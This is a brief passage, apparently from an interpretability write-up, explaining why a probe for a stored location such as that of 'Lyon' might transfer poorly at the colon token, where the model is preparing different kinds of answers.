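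Poor transfer at the colon would also be hard to interpret, because by then the model is preparing to output a number, a city's name or a year. A probe trained on prompts for one kind of answer might fail on prompts for another even if the location stored at "Lyon" had not changed.
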